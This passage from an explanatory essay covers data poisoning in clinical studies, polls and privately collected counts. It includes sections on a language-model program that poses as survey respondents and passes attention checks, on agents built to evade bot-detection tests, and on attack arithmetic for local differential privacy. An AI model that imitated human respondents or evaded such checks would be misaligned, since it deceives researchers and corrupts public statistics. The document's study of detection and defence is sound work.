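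In the other episode, several reviews that pooled randomised trials concluded that ivermectin reduced deaths from COVID-19. *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)* recounts that some of those trials appear to have been partly or wholly fabricated, and that the evidence no longer supported a clear benefit once reviewers excluded them. The spreadsheet for one trial contained repeating blocks of data. Limiting each source's share would reduce the harm from one bad trial among many, but it can't help when a single vendor supplies the entire database.

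Knowing where each record came from also lets the analyst compare sources. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) studies this for models that make predictions. As with the probability estimates discussed earlier, if an attacker controls a fixed share of the records, collecting more data doesn't overcome the problem. But if the attacker controls that share of the sources instead, and it is less than half, a method can approach the best possible accuracy as the number of records from each source grows. Merging all the records before applying a robust method doesn't work, because it discards the information about sources. Recruiting more sources doesn't necessarily help either if each contributes only a few records.

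Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, measured the benefit for a simpler task, estimating how common each of several values is. If a small share ε of the sources is hostile and each source supplies k records, the best achievable error is proportional to ε/√k. Suppose 50% of the true answers to a question are "yes" and 10% of the sources are hostile. If each source supplies one record, the attacker can answer "yes" every time and raise the overall percentage by five points. With 100 records per source, the percentages from honest sources typically vary by about five points, so a source that reports 100% is obvious. Hostile sources that report 60% look ordinary but raise the overall percentage by only one point.

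The example assumes that honest sources sample the same population. Qiao and Valiant allow them to differ, but their guarantee weakens in proportion to the difference. Hospitals can serve very different patients, so a hospital with unusual records may be honest. Neither result covers treatment effects. A site with 200 records, as in Kim's simulation, may also have too few rarely treated patients for a useful comparison with other sites.

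### What the audit leaves out

The audit's worst case covers only the records in the catalogue. Kim's catalogues reuse the characteristics of genuine patients, so a real attacker might do more damage by inventing a kind of patient that isn't in the study. But some catalogue records may be medically impossible, because the method doesn't check every relationship between the outcomes it sets and the patient's characteristics. Kim recommends finalizing the catalogue and the limits before checking which candidate records do the most harm.

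The calculations also use the original standard error, although new records would change it, and leave out attacks on the scaling of the data. The theory covers simple regression models for treatment and outcome, but many analysts use more flexible machine-learning methods. The audit measures how vulnerable an estimate is to poisoning and doesn't detect poisoning that has already happened. It also doesn't replace the usual checks for unmeasured differences between treated and untreated patients, because a result can pass one test and fail the other.

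The audit considers only added records, not deleted records, blanked fields or existing records altered by attackers. Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, studied alterations in a related problem, estimating how well one treatment policy would work from records of patients treated under another. Many of the methods weight each patient's history by the probability of its treatments under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. This weight is the product of the ratios at each step, so if the new policy always prescribes a treatment that the old one gave half the time, ten steps produce a weight of 1,024.

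The attack finds the records with the most influence on the estimate and changes them by a limited amount. Altering 3% to 5% of the recorded states produced an error of more than 340% in an HIV simulator and 100% in a standard car-driving task. Methods that divide by the total weight usually resisted the attack better. Lobo and colleagues also kept every estimated treatment probability at 0.01 or more, but this doesn't prevent extreme weights, since two steps at that minimum already give a weight of 10,000. Large weights weren't the only problem, because the methods that failed badly in the HIV simulator were those that fit a model of future benefits.

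In a randomised trial, the analyst knows the probability of treatment and can avoid extreme weights, but someone who controls the assignment can still bias the result. Trial reports usually compare the average characteristics of the two groups to show that they are balanced. In *Covariate Balancing Methods for Randomized Controlled Trials Are Not Adversarially Robust*, Babaei, Alemohammad and Baraniuk (2021) searched for assignments that pass this check but give a wrong estimate. On data with simulated outcomes, they found well-balanced groups whose estimated effect was wrong by more than six times the standard deviation of estimates under random assignment. The worst-case error didn't shrink in larger trials, although chance errors did.

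That search used both potential outcomes for every participant, but nobody can know both. When the researchers estimated the missing outcomes, the attack produced an average error of 1.5 standard deviations, about a fifth of the worst case. Chance alone produces an error at least that large in about 13% of trials. Even this version needs the outcomes of a completed trial on the same people, so an attacker planning a new trial would have to predict those outcomes from earlier data. An independent party could prevent the attack by drawing the assignments at random and keeping them from the researchers.

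## Fake participants in polls and in privately collected counts

Limits on each contributor work only if the analyst can tell contributors apart. In an online poll, or a count collected from people's phones, one attacker can pose as many participants without changing anyone else's records.

If a poll of 1,600 people splits 808 to 792, 17 fake answers for the trailing candidate put that candidate ahead, 809 to 808. An attacker needs one more fake answer than the leader's margin in votes, so overturning a one-point lead takes about 1% fake answers, whatever the size of the poll. The margin of error on each candidate's share is about 2.5 points in this example, so a careful reader would call the race a tie before and after the attack, but headlines tend to report who is ahead.

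### A language model that answers surveys

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that completes surveys by itself. One part reads the page and enters the answers, imitating human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The other part is a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which bases its answers on an invented person's age, race, education, income, party and state, and on its earlier answers. Its general prompt of about 500 words contains no guidance on particular questions.

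Westwood tested the program on 20 attention checks, 300 times each, with a new invented person each time. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have done anything impossible, such as visiting the moon. It declined 97.7% of the tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as writing FORTRAN code. Having the program complete a typical survey cost about five cents, while a standard survey pays the participant $1.50.

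One extra instruction to favour the Republicans raised their candidate's share on a question about the 2028 election from 38% to 97%. The fake respondents still reported about the same mix of party loyalties, so an analyst who checked only that mix would see nothing wrong.

To save time, Westwood generated the test answers without running the component that imitates a human at a keyboard. The 99.8% figure therefore applies to checks on the content of the answers, not to checks on typing or the device.

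Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead. The calculation uses the same arithmetic as the example above, and Westwood did not add fake answers to any real poll. Westwood also calculated that 55 to 97 fake answers would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. Both ends of that range are 45 answers above the number needed to reverse the lead, and those 45 answers produce a new lead of about 2.7 points. But 2.7 points is roughly the margin of error for one candidate's share. The margin for the gap between two candidates is about twice as large, and exceeding it would take around 80 more answers than reversing the lead.

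The attacker also has to get fake participants into the sample. If a pollster draws 1,600 people at random from a panel of 100,000, an attacker who wants 17 of them to be fake needs about 1,060 fake accounts on the panel. If the pollster instead accepts anyone who clicks on an advertisement, 17 fake accounts may be enough.

### Bogus respondents in opt-in polls

Opt-in polls, which people sign up for themselves, attracted insincere answers long before language models could fill in surveys. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, compared more than 60,000 interviews from six sources for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, reported living abroad, repeatedly gave answers unrelated to the question, or approved of everything. Bogus respondents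 made up 4% to 7% of the opt-in samples but 1% of two panels recruited from random home addresses. About 84% of the bogus respondents passed an attention check, and 87% passed a check for answering too quickly.

The bogus respondents' careless answers leaned towards approval instead of cancelling out, which made them more damaging. Of these respondents, 78% approved of President Trump and 84% approved of the health care law, Obamacare. Removing them lowered the share of people who thought the country was heading in the right direction by two percentage points in the opt-in panels and four in a crowdsourced sample, but hardly changed the figures for party affiliation.

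Bogus respondents do much more damage to estimates of rare opinions in small groups. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* examines a December 2023 opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. If bogus respondents caused the whole gap and all of them agreed, they would have made up about 17.5% of the under-30s in the opt-in poll, and a larger share if only some of them agreed.

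Something similar may have happened in Britain, where a report for the Bible Society described a revival in churchgoing, especially among the young. Lamb's *No miraculous rebirth of UK churchgoing, polling firm admits* reports that the Society withdrew the report after the polling company YouGov admitted that its data contained potentially fraudulent responses. According to NatCen's *No revival in sight*, YouGov will repeat the survey with tighter controls. Neither account suggests that anyone set out to invent a revival, but people who cheat for money can bias a result even if they don't care what it is.

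*Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods* describes a survey of Californian families about specialist care for children in which fraudulent records outnumbered valid ones by 1.4 to 1. The contamination fraction was therefore 58%, above the 50% at which even a median becomes unreliable. The fraudulent records made care look easier to get than it was. Looking for duplicate internet addresses caught one in ten of them, and asking for both age and year of birth caught one in five. Two commercial tools together missed about a quarter. Even if those tools rejected no valid records, about 26% of the remaining records would be fraudulent.

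### How weighting multiplies a fake answer

Pollsters usually give some answers more weight than others. If people under 30 are 20% of the population but only 5% of the sample, each of them gets a weight of 4. In the poll of 1,600, 80 young respondents would then count as 320. If the weighted result is a one-point lead, spread evenly over the age groups, five fake respondents who claim to be under 30 can reverse it, compared with 17 if there were no weighting. If the sample had only 20 young people, two fakes would be enough.

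Treatment studies have the same weakness, because one patient can count as fifty. It is worse in opt-in polls because bogus respondents tend to claim to be young or Hispanic, possibly to qualify for surveys aimed at those groups. But weighting limits their effect, because the under-30 group never counts for more than 20% of the result, however many fakes claim to belong to it.

Pollsters often trim extreme weights. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) trimmed them at the 1st and 99th percentiles, so no weight could exceed the one at the 99th percentile. This rule would change nothing in the example, because 5% of the respondents share the highest weight. A fixed cap of 2 would halve each fake respondent's influence but leave young people underrepresented.

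### Replies from the survey industry

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey is much easier than remaining undetected in a managed panel. Platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep a history for each account, check devices, and look for unusual patterns across many surveys. A fake respondent would have to build a credible record and pass all these checks, which Westwood's program never faced. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.

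The objection is strong, because nobody has shown fake accounts persisting in such a panel in the numbers an attack needs. The reply's complaint that Westwood withheld the code is less fair. Westwood states in the manuscript that the code for generating the responses is available and that only the scripts for submitting them are not.

Prolific also funded a study of how common AI respondents are, which Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes. Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. In a test, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders examine the tool.

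Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) give a more independent estimate in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that almost all of them passed and many AI agents failed. The best test flagged answers typed with too few keystrokes or too even a rhythm. Another used hidden instructions that only a program would read.

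Only 2.4% of the people who were watched failed any of the five tests. On the seven platforms, the failure rate varied greatly by platform, from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk, which has since stopped taking new customers. Some of those failures will be people who pasted in text or looked up answers, so the rates are not counts of AI agents.

Zhang and colleagues also asked experts to build agents that could escape detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. They never caught a seventh, whose designer knew every test, but this designer did not attempt Google's reCAPTCHA, one of the five tests. The seventh agent took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent is too slow and expensive to make money.

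That conclusion doesn't apply to an attacker who cares about the result. At $6.23 each, the 17 answers that reverse the lead in the example cost about $106. The designer's knowledge of the tests was harder to get than the money, so the paper's most useful advice is probably that researchers should keep changing their tests.

### Checking the answers

The cost of less elaborate agents is also falling. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents through a survey 40 times each. Three agents used freely downloadable models on the researchers' own computer, so each survey cost only the electricity. Every agent failed at least one check, but not all failed the same ones. A hidden instruction caught the three free agents every time but never caught the four fully commercial ones. A log of attempts to paste text caught two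 of the commercial agents every time and missed the rest.

Rilla and colleagues found that written answers separated agents from people better than timing or ratings did. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing text detectors did little better than chance against agents that imitate a whole respondent. Both results can hold because Rilla and colleagues measured the distance between the average agent and the average person, and two groups can have very different averages even if many of their members are hard to tell apart. Their measure probably also favours text, because it adds up small differences over the many numbers that represent each written answer.

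Wang and colleagues combined several behavioural signs into a method that was 14 percentage points more likely than the best text detector to rank a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) also found that copying and pasting was a fairly reliable sign that a respondent had used a language model. An attacker can avoid pasting by having the program type its answers, as Westwood's does, but then the typing rhythm has to look human too.

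### Checking who is answering

If a pollster can't tell from the answers whether a respondent is real, they can check the respondent's identity. Mercer tested one way to do this in an opt-in survey of 11,114 Americans just after the 2024 election. Respondents could give their name and address, which the researchers looked up in a national file of registered voters. They compared this method with a commercial prescreening service and with four trap questions, such as whether the respondent had ever visited the International Space Station (10% said yes).

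| Screening method | Share of respondents removed | Share of the rest who said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% |
| Prescreening | 48% | 2% |
| Matching to the voter file | 64% | 12% |

Matching made the sample worse. Half the respondents refused to give their details, and only 3% of them said yes to ten of those questions, against 12% of those who agreed. Almost nobody could truthfully say yes to ten, so those who refused were mostly sincere. Some bogus respondents gave details good enough to match, possibly someone else's. The check therefore removed honest people who valued their privacy and kept many bogus respondents.

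The trap questions did best, but Westwood's program passed this kind of check every time. The survey also dates from 2024, when most bogus respondents were probably people or simple scripts.

Removing the bogus respondents made the survey's estimate of the election result less accurate. Before screening, the survey showed Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48%. After screening, Harris led by three to seven points, although Trump had won. The sincere respondents leaned towards Harris, and the bogus ones, who seem to have named whoever won, had offset that lean.

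A stricter check might ask for an identity document or a live photograph. Westwood suggests something of this kind but points out that it raises privacy concerns and doesn't guarantee that the verified person is the one who answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific, which advertises its participants as ID-checked. In that study, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question.

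People can also sell verified accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Leib Litman invited suspected bots to video interviews and found people in other countries answering for money. Litman also found Facebook posts offering MTurk worker accounts for sale.

Identity checks make each additional fake account more expensive, which matters against an attacker who needs a thousand of them. Random recruitment protects better because nobody can volunteer. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* calculates that five fake accounts taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day each could earn $30,000 a month on opt-in sites, while a member of Pew's own panel, which recruits by post from random addresses, could earn about $22. Low pay wouldn't deter a political attacker, but they would still need a mailed invitation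 to join the panel.

### Counts from randomised answers

Some organisations want overall counts without learning any one person's answer. A phone maker, for example, may want to know which apps are popular but not who uses them. Under local differential privacy, each device randomises its answer before sending it, so the collector never sees the true one.

The simplest method is k-ary randomised response. With k possible answers, the device sends the true one with probability p and each of the others with probability q, where

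p = e^a / (e^a + k − 1)

q = 1 / (e^a + k − 1)

Here a is the privacy level. Changing a person's true answer can change the probability of any report by at most a factor of e^a, so a lower a means stronger privacy. With ten possible answers and a privacy level of 1, p is 0.232 and q is 0.085. The phone then sends a false answer more than three times out of four, so anyone can plausibly deny that the answer their phone reported is true.

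The collector can still estimate the totals. If N users send c reports of some answer, the estimated number who truly hold it is

(c − Nq) / (p − q)

Subtracting Nq removes the reports expected even if nobody held the answer. Dividing by p − q is necessary because someone who holds the answer adds, on average, only p − q more reports than someone who does not.

If 10,000 people use ten apps equally, each app has 1,000 users and gets about 1,000 reports. The formula then gives (1,000 − 853)/0.147, or about 1,000 users. Randomising adds an error with a standard deviation of about 200 users.

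### What one fake user is worth

A fake user can skip the randomising and always send the target answer. This adds a whole report, and the correction formula then scales it up as though it had gone through the randomising. One fake user therefore counts as

(1 − q) / (p − q)

honest holders of the target. With ten apps at privacy level 1, this is 0.915/0.147, or about 6.2. If 100 fake users join the 10,000 real ones, the target's estimated total rises from 1,000 to about 1,624. The other nine apps lose about 58 users each.

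With 100 apps of 100 users each, a fake user counts as 59 people, and the same 100 fake users raise the target app's estimated number of users from 100 to about 5,960. This makes an app with 1% of the users appear to have 59%.

The multiplier depends on how much privacy the collector promises and on the number of possible answers:

| Privacy level | 2 answers | 10 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
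| 0.5 (strongest) | 2.5 | 14.9 | 154 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 59 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 16 |
| 4 (weakest) | 1.02 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

A collector could reduce the multiplier by weakening the privacy. But at privacy level 4 with ten possible answers, the device sends the true answer 86% of the time, which gives little protection to people with sensitive answers.

The poll of 1,600 would also be easier to reverse under this system. With two answers at privacy level 1, each fake adds to one candidate's estimate and subtracts from the other's, so eight fakes are enough on average instead of 17. However, the randomising alone adds an error to the lead with a standard deviation of about 77 votes, so the method is unsuitable for measuring a lead of 16.

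Inspecting reports one at a time won't reveal the fakes, because an honest device could have sent any of them. With ten apps, for example, an honest user of some other app reports the target one time in twelve. An unexpected jump in the target's total may be the only clue, but a genuinely popular new app would cause one too.

### Promoting ten items at once

*Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) studies how an attacker can raise the estimates of several items together. In its strongest method, the maximal gain attack, the attacker picks the fake reports that most increase those items' combined estimated share.

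Some protocols make this easier than others. In optimised unary encoding (OUE), a device sends a list of 1s and 0s, with one entry for each item. The entry for the user's true item is 1 with probability 0.5, and at privacy level 1 each other entry is 1 with probability 0.269. A fake user can send a 1 for every target, and each of these counts as (1 − 0.269)/(0.5 − 0.269), or about 3.2 honest holders of that item. If 5% of users are fake and there are ten targets, the targets' combined estimated share rises by 0.05 × 10 × 3.16 = 1.58, which equals the gain that Cao and colleagues give.

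A rise of 1.58 is impossible for real shares, which can't add up to more than one. The first defence, normalisation, rescales the estimates so that they are never negative and add up to one. This cut the rise from 1.58 to 0.46, still enough to make ten obscure items look like about half of the market.

The second defence looks for fake users by the patterns in their reports, and under OUE it reduced the gain to almost zero. An honest user who holds none of the ten targets would report all ten together about once in 500,000 times, so fake users who always do so are easy to find. The defence doesn't work when the attacker has only one target, because 27% of honest users who don't hold that target report it anyway. For that case, Cao and colleagues propose a third defence, which tries to identify the promoted item instead of the fake users.

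Optimised local hashing (OLH) is harder to defend. Each device picks a random rule that sorts the items into a few groups, then reports the rule and a randomised group. An attacker can search for rules that put many targets in the same group. Different fake users can use different rules, which presumably makes them harder to recognise. With ten random targets, the attack still gained 0.43 when the collector used both normalisation and the search for fake users.

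*Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Frequent Itemset Mining Protocols* (2024) extends these attacks to more complicated data, in protocols that find items people often hold together, such as products in the same shopping basket.

### Why better statistics can't remove the conflict

The attacks above exploit particular protocols, but a short argument covers every protocol in which each user sends one report and there are two possible answers. Let P_yes(r) and P_no(r) be the probabilities that an honest yes-user and an honest no-user send report r. The privacy guarantee requires P_yes(r) to be at least e^(−a) × P_no(r). A fake user can therefore draw reports from the distribution

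R(r) = [P_yes(r) − e^(−a) P_no(r)] / (1 − e^(−a))

which is never negative and adds up to one. Rearranging it gives

R(r) = P_no(r) + [P_yes(r) − P_no(r)] / (1 − e^(−a))

At privacy level a, one fake user changes the mix of reports as much as 1/(1 − e^(−a)) honest people switching from no to yes. At level 1 this is 1.58, the same as for randomised response, so no protocol for two-answer questions can do better. At level 0.1 it is 10.5. If 9.5% of the users are then fake and everyone else answers no, the reports have exactly the same distribution as if everyone answered yes. No correction formula or outlier test can separate the two cases, however many users take part.

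Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved lower bounds on the damage an attacker can do to any non-interactive protocol, meaning one in which users don't respond to one another's reports. When privacy is strong or there are many possible answers, an attacker who controls a small fraction of the users can completely hide the true distribution. They also found that protocols that are equally accurate with honest users can differ greatly in their resistance to manipulation. A collector who compares protocols only on accuracy could therefore choose one that is needlessly easy to manipulate.

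The conflict comes from adding noise to each answer separately. Cheu and colleagues recommend cryptographic methods that let users' devices compute a joint total without revealing any individual answer, so only the total needs noise. In the example with ten apps, noise with a standard deviation of about three users would then give privacy level 1, compared with about 200 when each device randomises its own answer. A fake user would count as one person instead of six. These methods need more computing and coordination, and they must also check that each hidden answer is valid, since otherwise a fake user could submit a single answer that counts as a thousand votes.

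Identity checks suit local privacy better than polls. Randomising protects the answer even when the collector knows who sent it, so a phone maker can require one report per verified account without weakening the privacy guarantee. This limits the number of fake users but not how much each one can shift the count, and a real customer with altered software can still skip the randomising.
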